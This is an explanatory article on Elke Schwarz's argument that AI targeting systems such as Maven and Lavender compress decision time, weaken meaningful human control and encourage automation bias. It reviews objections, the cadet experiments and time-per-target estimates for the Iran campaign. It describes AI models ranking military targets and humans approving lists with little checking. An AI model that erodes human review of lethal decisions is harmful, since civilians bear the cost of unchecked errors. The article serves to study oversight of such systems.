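# Elke Schwarz on speed and decision-making in AI-enabled warfare

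## What does Elke Schwarz say about speed in AI-enabled war?

Elke Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who studies the ethics of military technology. She argues that artificial intelligence gives people less time to decide whether to use force, and that armed forces that pursue speed leave little room for deliberation, doubt or restraint. She makes this claim most strongly in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), where she calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation".

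Schwarz's idea of deliberation includes moral reflection as well as checking a target against the law. In her account, people have moral agency when they can take responsibility towards those their decisions affect, which requires room to reflect. Restraint means not using force that is available and may even be lawful. For example, a commander shows restraint by deciding not to bomb a column of retreating conscripts when the law would allow it. No rule requires this decision, which is why Schwarz worries about a way of fighting that leaves time only for applying rules.

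Few people dispute that the time between identifying a target and striking it is getting shorter. *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026), a UN report carried by Global Issues, covers a briefing in which Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was crowding out human decisions as that time shrank. American commanders describe the same change as an achievement. The dispute is over how it affects the people who decide, and whether armed forces have any choice about it.

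### Where AI saves time in the kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. US doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If the target is a missile launcher mounted on a truck, for example, someone has to notice it, establish exactly where it is and track it as it moves. A staff then works out whether to attack it, with which weapon and at what risk to nearby civilians. A commander approves the strike, and a crew fires. Analysts then study images of the site to see whether the launcher still works and needs a second strike.

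Much of this is sorting and cross-checking, which people do slowly. The best-known software for speeding it up is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning that it sorts data and proposes targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the modest aim of using image recognition to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what Maven had become by the time the United States began its air campaign against Iran in February 2026.

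Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Image-recognition tools flag, classify and track objects in the data, so analysts can start with flagged objects instead of hours of raw footage.

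Choosing among the candidate targets also takes less time. From late 2024, Maven ran together with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and commanders could use the two to list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, communications nodes, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. The software also picks out the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and suggests the munitions and line of attack. A commander can then select a strike package by clicking on a screen. After the strike, the system can go through the damage reports and draw up a new target list within minutes, according to Klare.

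In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence institute, describe Maven as a platform that hosts many tools, including some for estimating harm to civilians. They write that the degree of automation varies from task to task, and that Maven is not a single algorithm that turns raw data into approved targets.

Formally, people still make the decisions. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone issues a strike order, commanders choose between the courses of action on offer, and commanders and analysts answer for mistakes. It is much harder to establish how thoroughly officers reviewed targets in Iran, where the RUSI researchers judge that the degree of human oversight remains unclear. Outsiders know a good deal about what Maven does but rather little about what its users do in the time they have left.

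Decision compression, the shortening of the time available for planning, checking and approving an attack, happens when a force uses the time saved by faster software to carry out more strikes or quicker ones. The software alone does not cause it, because a staff that receives its target list in minutes instead of days could spend the saved time on checking. In an invented example, ten officers review 100 proposed targets over a twelve-hour shift, and each target gets 72 minutes of one officer's attention. With 1,000 proposals, each gets about seven minutes. The time per target falls whenever the list grows faster than the staff.

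Schwarz expects armed forces to use the time AI saves for striking, because she thinks speed is the purpose of these systems, not a side effect. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), she says their main appeal is the ability to outpace an enemy, and writes that where speed is a key factor, "time horizons for decision making inevitably shrink". "Inevitably" is probably too strong, since commanders can cap the number of strikes or add reviewers. But her argument still holds if forces that bought the software for its speed seldom want to do either.

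### Why the argument covers more than autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has centred on the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) gives the example of a group of Russian drones that flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drones were beyond their operators' control, guided by software trained to pick out fuel canisters. One miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all.

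Maven works under a different arrangement, usually called a human in the loop, in which a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. Governments and companies consider this difference very important. Klare reports that Anthropic supplied the model that helped Maven's users draw up target lists but refused to work on autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon barred it from military work for that refusal and a similar one over domestic surveillance.

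Schwarz wrote in 2021 that the ethical difficulty lies in the "mundane" selection work that software does out of sight, as well as in the moment when a machine kills. She therefore counts some systems that others would call decision support as lethal autonomous systems, provided that the software does much of the selecting and the person mainly confirms. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project for ground vehicles. Its software was to scan sensor data and give the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. The goal was to acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as crews could by hand. The Army stressed that the machine could not pull the trigger, and one of its engineers compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. Schwarz thinks this settles less than it seems to, because a gunner with a few seconds and a ready-made list may have neither the knowledge nor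 the time to use the formal power to refuse.

Schwarz's broad category suits an argument about time, because shortening the time for decisions can affect the person who approves a strike as much as the person who only supervises a weapon. But it obscures a difference between decision-support software and some defensive weapons. A staff can use Maven slowly and reject a proposal after a day's thought, whereas a ship's gun has only seconds to stop an incoming missile. With decision support, the loss of time depends on how an armed force chooses to work, so critics can press for a different choice without asking anyone to give up the software. Schwarz does not object to every military use of AI. At a panel discussion in London in March 2025, she agreed that it would be most useful for back-office tasks and said that it was not good enough for lethal ones.

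### Speed as an advantage, control as a standard

Soldiers want speed because they are competing with an opponent who is also making decisions. Tempo is the rate at which a force decides and acts compared with its opponent, so a headquarters that takes an hour over each decision has a high tempo if the enemy needs three hours, but a low one if the enemy needs ten minutes. Decision advantage is the aim of deciding both better and faster than the opponent. Major General Rupert Jones, a retired British officer, said at the same panel, reported in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, that "you're racing your adversary to make better, quicker decisions than they can". He added that the side which decides faster will probably gain momentum even when its decisions are imperfect. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US forces fighting Iran, likewise credited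 AI tools with helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Elise Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, goes further and expects differences in the capacity and speed of decision-making to prove decisive in military competition.

All three link "better" with "faster", and Schwarz disputes that link. She thinks that past some point a force gains speed at the expense of judgement, and that the people inside the system will find it hard to notice when they have passed that point.

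Schwarz judges this against the standard of meaningful human control, which requires that a person have enough information, time and power to direct or stop a use of force. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. They disagree about a ban, but Schwarz notes a consensus among them that humans should keep a meaningful or appropriate level of control. Definitions of the standard usually require that operators be properly trained and know the target, the system and the setting, that the system be predictable and well tested, and that there be a chance to intervene in time. Compressing decision time directly reduces the chance to intervene. It also makes it harder for operators to know the target, the system and the setting, because they need time to understand the information on their screens.

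Schwarz also links time pressure to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. She told the London audience that people tend to trust a machine's decision more when they have "less time to overrule" it. If she is right, haste gives an officer less time to find an error and also makes the officer less inclined to look for one. Philosophy cannot settle this claim about how people behave, which needs experiments and evidence from actual wars.

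### How the argument developed

Schwarz worked on political theory and drones before turning to military AI. Her Queen Mary University of London staff profile, *Professor Elke Schwarz*, lists a first degree in business, a master's in conflict studies from King's College London and a doctorate from the London School of Economics. Her book *Death Machines: The Ethics of Violent Technologies* appeared in 2018. She is also Vice-Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on robotic weapons, so she takes part in the policy dispute as well as studying it. The organisers of the Swedish Defence University's *Open seminar* (2026) placed her on one side of that dispute when they paired her, for a discussion in October 2026, with Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force intelligence officer who argues that human and machine judgement can complement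 each other.

Speed became a theme of Schwarz's in 2018 and 2019. In a 2025 podcast interview, she told the Carnegie Council that she had been struck at the time by the military's use of software business terms such as agility and iteration, and by the new priority on speed and scale that came with them. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview* in 2023, she described the result as "shaping the military in the image of Silicon Valley".

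Her academic texts extended the theme beyond the individual operator. In the 2021 paper, she doubted that a person working with AI-enabled weapons can control them in any morally meaningful sense, partly because the machine works too fast. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz challenged the claim that autonomous weapons would kill more ethically because they kill without emotion, and placed such weapons within the history of systematic killing. In 2025 she turned to the investors and governments who set the pace, writing about venture capital in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* and criticising the British defence review in *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military*. Her argument in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) was that "responsible AI" programmes concentrate on legal compliance and neglect what it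 means to act ethically with technologies of "accelerated lethality", because responsibility is something people owe to one another and cannot be a property of a weapon.

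## Why does Schwarz think moral judgement needs time?

Schwarz starts from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people could lose control of their machines simply by being too slow. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning, as evidence against the common assumption that a machine can do only what its makers put into it and therefore stays open to correction. He allowed that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but perhaps only after it had finished its task, when criticism could no longer prevent harm.

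An off switch does not solve this problem, because someone has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over for lack of information about the body's position. An officer who has the authority to cancel a strike but learns what is wrong with it a minute too late has much the same problem.

Schwarz builds on this warning across several texts and does not number her steps. Put in order, they are:

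1. People and machines work on different timescales, as Wiener warned, so a person may be unable to correct a fast machine before it does harm.
2. A person who works with AI targeting software does not control it from outside, like a simple tool. In her 2021 paper on meaningful human control, Schwarz argues that the software shapes what the person notices and considers.
3. To act as a moral agent, a person needs adequate knowledge, a decision that is their own, and room to reflect. The first two conditions come from the 2021 paper and the third from *On the new demise of ethics*, the essay that Schwarz wrote for the Nuffield Foundation in 2025.
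4. AI targeting systems undermine these conditions, partly by leaving little time and partly by pressing people to act. This step also comes from the 2021 paper.
5. Restraint weakens when a system of killing removes the occasions on which someone might hesitate or refuse. Renic and Schwarz draw this premise from the history of mass violence in *Crimes of Dispassion*.
6. Therefore, armed forces that use AI to kill faster leave the people involved less room for moral judgement, or none at all.

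### The person inside the system

Schwarz finds it reasonable to treat a rifle as a neutral tool that serves its user's purpose and leaves the user responsible for the result. Much of the debate about weapons treats technology in general this way, but she thinks this is wrong for software that sorts information before a person sees it. She borrows the term "cognitive assemblage" from the literary scholar Katherine Hayles for a network of people and machines whose decisions affect one another, often without the people noticing. Hayles's example is the digital assistant on a phone, which takes over some of its users' memory and navigation and makes them behave more alike. In targeting, an officer judges a list of objects that the software has already picked out, and may never ask what is missing from it.

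This premise alone does not show that the software makes people less careful. A screen that put a nearby hospital at the top in red would also shape an officer's attention, but towards caution. Schwarz also needs the claim that these systems favour speed and efficiency, and that claim rests on why armed forces buy them.

Schwarz uses an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to explain what such an officer risks losing. On this account, a moral agent must see herself as one, in a social setting with values and expectations. She must also know enough to foresee the likely results of her actions, and the decision must be her own, free from duress and undue influence. Following Alexander Leveringhaus, Schwarz adds that people can show mercy or pity even to an enemy, and so can make a choice that nobody programmed and no rule suggests.

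She then describes cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on control. The cognitive limit comes from how people think under pressure. Schwarz follows the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who distinguishes deliberative reasoning from the quick, automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. The faster and more autonomous the system, the less likely they are to deliberate, and automation bias adds to the problem. Schwarz concedes that training and long experience might overcome this limit, but argues that developers update AI systems so often that operators' understanding keeps going out of date. An armed force could retrain its operators after each update, though it would lose some of the speed it wanted.

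The epistemic limit is that operators don't know why the software recommends something. An operator who receives a doubtful order from a commander usually knows something of that commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge the order. Operators have no such background knowledge about software. Schwarz also cites two defence researchers, Richard Breton and Éloi Bossé, who found that operators can intervene usefully only when the situation on the screen matches a mental model in their long-term memory. Such models take time to form. Working out what went wrong also takes time. In 2010, trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes, and it took years to establish the cause. So part of what Schwarz calls a lack of knowledge is a lack of time before, during and after the decision.

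### Less time and more pressure to act

One of the two claims in Schwarz's temporal limit is about pace. Phalanx and SeaRAM, which defend ships against incoming missiles, complete their task within a few seconds. When software has gathered and assessed the data and the military wants an answer in seconds, a person can hardly control the result, "morally or otherwise". Schwarz expects systems that calculate in nanoseconds to make this worse.

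This claim is very strong for ship defence, where nobody can delay an incoming missile, but it holds for staff working through a list of buildings only if someone makes them hurry.

AI targeting systems predict what will happen and prescribe what to do about it. Schwarz also argues that this turns people's attention towards the future and prompts them "toward action rather than deliberation". A recommendation creates a sense of urgency, and people have to take it largely on trust.

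Suppose an analyst receives a message that a vehicle is probably a missile launcher, that it will probably leave within forty minutes, and that a certain aircraft could destroy it. The prediction creates a deadline, even though no superior has set one. The analyst can agree by simply passing the message on, but disagreeing requires finding a reason, which uses up the forty minutes. Software that only proposes targets never suggests leaving one alone, so any restraint has to come from the person.

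This second claim explains how people could feel hurried even when they have time. Schwarz supports it by reasoning about how the systems work, but she cites no experiment in which people acted sooner on a prediction than on a plain description of the same facts. The effect must also depend on a system's design, since a system could predict that the families in a building will leave by evening and recommend waiting. Schwarz would probably answer that armed forces are not asking for such systems, since she notes that the Pentagon's stated aim for its military AI was greater lethality.

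She also expects the harm to build up. People who rarely have to make hard moral decisions may lose the ability to make them, which she calls a de-skilling of moral faculties. If so, an officer given an extra hour to decide might no longer know how to use it. Schwarz presents this as a risk, not a finding. She is "doubtful" that people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires. She still values meaningful human control as a legal concept because it secures at least a minimum of human involvement.

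### Why ethics takes time

Schwarz devotes much of her 2025 essay to disputing the idea that moral judgement is a calculation. If it were, a faster computer would do it better. She traces the idea through the trolley problem, in which a person must choose between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and diverting it to kill one. Philosophers have produced many versions of this puzzle, each changing one variable to see whether the answer changes. Schwarz sees the same habit of thought in military estimates of collateral damage, in which staff calculate how many civilians a strike might kill and compare the result with what is permissible.

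Schwarz thinks that even after a strike passes this test, someone still has to take responsibility for the deaths and ask whether to strike at all, whereas a purely calculating decision-maker would consider the matter settled. She describes ethics as an open-ended, deliberative practice between people that rests on vulnerability and trust. Taking responsibility also means living with the discomfort of a question that has no clean solution.

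This is why Schwarz sees a conflict between ethics and speed. Moral reflection is open-ended, whereas she thinks AI works best at speed and scale, on problems with a clear end point. An armed force that wants a quick answer therefore has to decide in advance when to stop thinking.

Anyone who judges a decision only by its results will reject Schwarz's argument here, because they will see no moral loss in skipping a slow discussion if a quick estimate spares more civilians. Schwarz replies that counting the dead is not enough. This is a disagreement about what ethics is, so measuring decision times will not resolve it.

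In the essay, Schwarz also objects to AI for a reason unrelated to time. She writes that computation always turns people into objects, because a system can identify a man as a target only by treating him as data. This would be true however long the system took, so giving officers more time would answer only part of her criticism.

### How systems wear down restraint

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz look for evidence in history. They accept that every army is a system and that the laws of war are a system of rules. Their concern is "intensified systematization", in which calculating, classifying and optimising for killing become paramount. To explain how ordinary people come to take part, they use the work of Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied atrocities and in 1973 described three processes that weaken moral inhibitions:

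- *Authorization*: people hand the decision to an authority and act without really deciding.
- *Routinization*: the work becomes a series of small tasks, so moral questions arise less often and people attend to the details instead of the meaning.
- *Dehumanization*: people stop seeing the victims as human, and lose some of their own capacity to act as independent moral beings.

Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. The machine's apparent superiority takes the place of a commanding authority, the workflow divides up the task, and the target appears as a pattern in data. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) illustrate routine with a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, which described operators signing off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds at that rate.

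Renic and Schwarz draw on a wide range of historical cases. In the Second Boer War, British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and cleared civilians from the land. In Vietnam, American commanders counted enemy bodies, which rewarded soldiers for killing and for defining the enemy broadly. The US drone programme began with a promise to strike only confirmed top-level terrorists, but its standards slipped as strikes became routine. They also discuss the classification of prisoners in Nazi camps, but stress that they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They conclude only that such weapons create conditions that "might facilitate moral infraction". A later article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), builds on their argument and goes further, claiming that "each and every humanitarian restraint"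 is in great jeopardy.

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, extend the argument to decision-support systems, after reports that Israel had used one called Gospel to produce targets in Gaza. They write that keeping people in the loop gives little comfort because what matters is "humanity", meaning a commitment to decency and restraint. A person in the loop who approves every target on the list adds no restraint.

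Renic and Schwarz argue that uncertainty about a target's identity leaves room for ethical reasoning, and so for someone to intervene. They cite John Emery's phrase "meaningful inefficiencies" for the slow points in a military process where people can deliberate. Speeding up the process tends to remove these points.

The history supports the claim about systems better than the claim about speed. Officials cleared the Boer farms and classified camp prisoners through slow administrative work. In these cases, few people had a real occasion to refuse, and an army can create that situation with quotas and a division of labour as well as with haste. Speed is one way to wear down restraint, but this evidence does not show that it is the most important.

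### Does speed exclude ethics or make it harder?

In the 2025 essay, Schwarz concludes that speed excludes ethics. She calls speed and ethical deliberation "utterly incompatible" and writes that AI-enabled warfare leaves "neither space nor reason for ethics to thrive". Elsewhere she draws the weaker conclusion that speed makes ethics harder. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz write that targeting systems devoted to speed and scale will "forever make difficult" the restrained use of violence. In *What is...the Role of Automation in War?*, an episode of Voices: The EISA Podcast, Schwarz says that the possibility of not killing "shrinks considerably".

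The strong claim is true only if moral judgement must happen at the moment of decision and fast systems always eliminate that moment. It would rule out using such systems to kill. The weaker claim does not specify how much time a given decision needs, and it allows for remedies such as slower procedures.

One objection is that people can exercise their judgement beforehand, when they write rules of engagement or review a target list. Wiener himself suggested something similar when he wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes this argument against critics of autonomous weapons. He argues that people determine which kinds of individuals and objects a weapon will attack, and the weapon only carries out their rules. He compares autonomous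 weapons to older ones such as CAPTOR, a sea mine that launches a torpedo at a passing submarine.

Schwarz and Renic reply that AI-enabled weapons identify targets from a much broader set of parameters than a mine does, and that nobody can know each target in advance. They ask whether programming such a weapon is "really the same" as deciding to kill in the moment. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, they add that targeting rules sometimes include people who should be spared, so someone has to be able to notice this and step in.

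Their reply shows that earlier judgement is not always enough, but not that it is useless. A commander can decide at leisure that nobody is to fire on retreating conscripts, and a crew can apply that order in a second. But the commander cannot write an exception for a case that nobody imagined. Advance judgement therefore works best where the situation is narrow and predictable, which is enough to defeat the strong claim but not the weaker one.

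Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that weapons that choose among targets within limits operators have already set mainly raise concerns about reliability and mistakes, whereas software that proposes targets may let people hand over the decision about who lives or dies. If they are right, the appeal to earlier judgement is a better defence of some autonomous weapons than of decision-support systems, even though a person approves every strike when those systems are used.

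In a rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller complained that Schwarz and Renic do not make clear whether they reject all comparison between humans and machines or simply expect machines to do worse. The complaint is fair, because if the comparison is legitimate, trials could in principle show that quick machines following careful rules spare more civilians than officers do. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will outperform people morally "an article of faith", but doubting that prediction does not justify refusing to test it.

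Another objection is that AI can give people more time to think by taking over the slow work on data. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, examine this idea for nuclear early warning, where less than 30 minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Software might detect a launch sooner and leave leaders longer to decide. But even a very accurate system can occasionally raise a false alarm, and its reasoning is often opaque, so people have to check what it reports. The time leaders gain is the time the software saves minus the time the checking takes. If the software saves six minutes but the checks take nine, for example, leaders have three minutes less to decide.

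Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this inherent shortage of time from an induced one, in which commanders press their staff to keep up with the machine. An induced shortage is easier to fix, because commanders can stop applying the pressure. Amoroso and colleagues recommend systems that deliberately slow down high-stakes decisions. If such systems work, the strong claim is again overstated, because AI and deliberation are compatible at least some of the time.

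Schwarz only partly explains why the time saved by machines could not go to deliberation. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz reject the proposal that a better process for combining people and machines would produce better decisions, because it still lets the logic of the system prevail. On this view, an officer with an extra hour would spend it studying a list that the software had drawn up. But the officer could instead call someone who knows the village, and Schwarz does not explain why that would fail. On the podcast, she describes machine speed as the value around which armed forces now arrange everything else. She may be right about their priorities, some of which they defend by pointing to faster opponents, but that does not rule out using the saved time to deliberate.

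The last objection is that people have committed atrocities after long and careful thought. The planners of the Boer clearances and the Nazi camps had plenty of time. Human judgement also fails in ordinary operations. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a finding that misidentification by people caused close to half of the civilian casualties US forces were responsible for in Afghanistan.

In answer to this objection, they write that people are no "foolproof safeguard" and that the worst cold-blooded killing came from human systems that left individuals little to decide. They would still rather have people who understand what they are doing and can stop, even if those people often fail, than machines that lack that capacity altogether. On this account, moral judgement needs time but time does not guarantee it, so the slow atrocities do not refute Schwarz.

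Moral judgement may not always need time. A soldier who sees a frightened face and lowers his rifle shows the mercy that Schwarz values, and he may need only a second to do it. In her 2021 paper, Schwarz treats quick, automatic thinking mainly as a source of error and leaves out such cases. In the 2025 essay, however, she asks that people in war become "habituated into thinking about humans as humans". Such a habit takes years to form but then works almost instantly. If it can restrain people even when they decide quickly, much of the time that moral judgement needs comes before the decision, in training and practice. That would make her worry about de-skilling more serious, because people lose habits they seldom use.

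## Do people defer to machines when they must decide quickly?

Schwarz argues that hurried people are likely to stop contradicting their machines because they have less time to check the machines' output and have come to see themselves as the inferior partner.

Schwarz draws on Missy Cummings, an engineer who wrote in 2004 that automation bias can keep people from looking for contradictory information, and that urgent work can make the bias worse. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, a paper for the journal Philosophy Today, Schwarz concludes that people trust a system "more so if time is of the essence". Her 2024 article *Gaza war* makes a slightly different claim, that people tend to trust computers "especially when they move too fast for us to follow". A longer deadline helps an officer who is short of time, but even an officer with all afternoon may be unable to retrace what the software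 did in a second.

### Promethean shame

Schwarz explains the feeling of inferiority using "Promethean shame", an idea the German philosopher Günther Anders described in the 1950s. In Greek myth, Prometheus gave people fire and with it the ability to make things. Anders thought modern people feel ashamed in front of the things they make. Engineers can repair a product, improve it or replace it with a better model, whereas people are born with limited abilities and their bodies decay. People who measure themselves by speed, efficiency and freedom from error will always compare badly with a machine built for those qualities.

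Schwarz argues that this shame leads people to look to technical systems for authority and absolution. Anders had already imagined computers as "oracle machines" that take over difficult decisions and relieve humans of the burden. Suppose an analyst has a hunch that a man on a target list is a schoolteacher, but the software has compared thousands of phone records. Someone ashamed of their slow and fallible mind will leave the name on the list, with or without a deadline. An armed force that prizes speed would make this worse, because it judges everyone's work by machines' greatest strength.

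Schwarz's diagnosis is philosophical, and she infers its military application largely from studies of commercial screens and apps. She says there is too little research on military ones. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), an American think tank, similarly criticizes legal and ethical scholars for often assuming that people will defer to AI targeting advice. It calls for rigorous study of how these systems affect decisions in war.

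### Experiments with civilians and cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias in 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by checking the shape of its wings and tail. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and others that testing was still under way.

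People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. If Promethean shame is a general modern condition, it is odd that the people least familiar with AI are the ones who reject its advice.

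In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets are future officers, but few can have any experience of real targeting.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are low partly because the total includes trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

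The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. The civilians got 52 per cent, when guessing would have given about 50. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the civilians' deference was probably sensible. However, practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's and who kept it. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes roughly 519 trials, and the analysis covers 516.

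One survey question bears directly on Promethean shame. Among the civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. The cadets also followed wrong advice less often, as Schwarz would expect given their lower opinion of AI. But in a statistical model that included group membership, a participant's trust in AI did not predict errors. Something else about the cadets, perhaps their training, may explain the difference.

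Neither experiment isolates the effect of haste. Participants had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft, and Kahn and colleagues give no separate results for the two limits. The harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of difficulty that Horowitz and Kahn found cannot be attributed to time alone. To test Schwarz's claim properly, researchers would show two groups the same pictures and advice, give one group ten seconds and the other two minutes, and count how often each adopted the wrong answer. The cadet study does show that a limit of a few seconds need not produce large-scale deference, at least in a simple task where nobody can die.

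Under real pressure, people can also err by distrusting the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes army and navy air defence among its case studies of how automation bias leads even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Haste may make people worse at judging a machine's advice without always making them more likely to follow it.

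### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The most widely quoted evidence that people at war defer to machines when hurried comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* summarises the officers as saying that the military had used an AI system called Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes Lavender as a tool that rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with armed groups.

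According to the officers, Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. Informed Comment (2024), a website on Middle Eastern affairs, quotes one officer as saying, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". The officer claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". The officers justified the light checks by citing an earlier manual review of several hundred names, which had reportedly found Lavender right 90 per cent of the time.

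The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the Guardian, in a statement reproduced in The Jamiat's *Death by algorithm*, that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Schwarz acknowledges that outsiders can hardly verify how the military used such systems, but finds the reports entirely plausible. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

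Even if the officers' account is right, it is a poor example of automation bias, which means believing a machine too readily. The officer who spoke of "zero added value" seems to have known that the check was nearly worthless and done it because superiors accepted it. Schwarz quotes another officer on the pressure from above: "We were constantly being pressured: bring us more targets." Kahn and colleagues draw the same distinction in general terms. When procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them.

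The length of the list didn't force anyone to decide in seconds either. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Fifty officers working twelve-hour shifts could have spent 20 minutes on every name and finished in about three weeks. Commanders who wanted targets sooner would have found this too slow, but the faster pace would then have been their choice.

If Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. That accuracy may also have made reviewers less likely to catch the mistakes. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has just seen nine correct names is less likely to check the tenth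 carefully. This can happen without time pressure, but a twenty-second limit would leave reviewers little chance to correct for it.

### How much time did reviewers have in Iran?

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the opening day of the war against Iran in February 2026 and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to the US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Klare reports a similar White House total for the first 38 days. On Voices: The EISA Podcast, Schwarz treated such numbers as a sign of an obsession with scale. She said operators must keep pace with the system's suggestions and have very little time to double-check them.

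Central Command says people remained in charge. Admiral Cooper wrote on 11 March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a post quoted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He did not say how many people reviewed each target or for how long. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson accepts that commanders make the final call but thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding (summarised in GZERO Media, 2026). She reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

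Dividing the available time by the number of targets gives a rough estimate of how long a reviewer could spend on each. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each. If fifty people were on duty at all times and each target needed only one reviewer, each target would get 72 minutes. The table applies the same calculation to the other figures, including the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour discussed below.

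| Pace | One reviewer | Twenty in parallel | Fifty in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4 minutes | 84 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in one hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 3 minutes |

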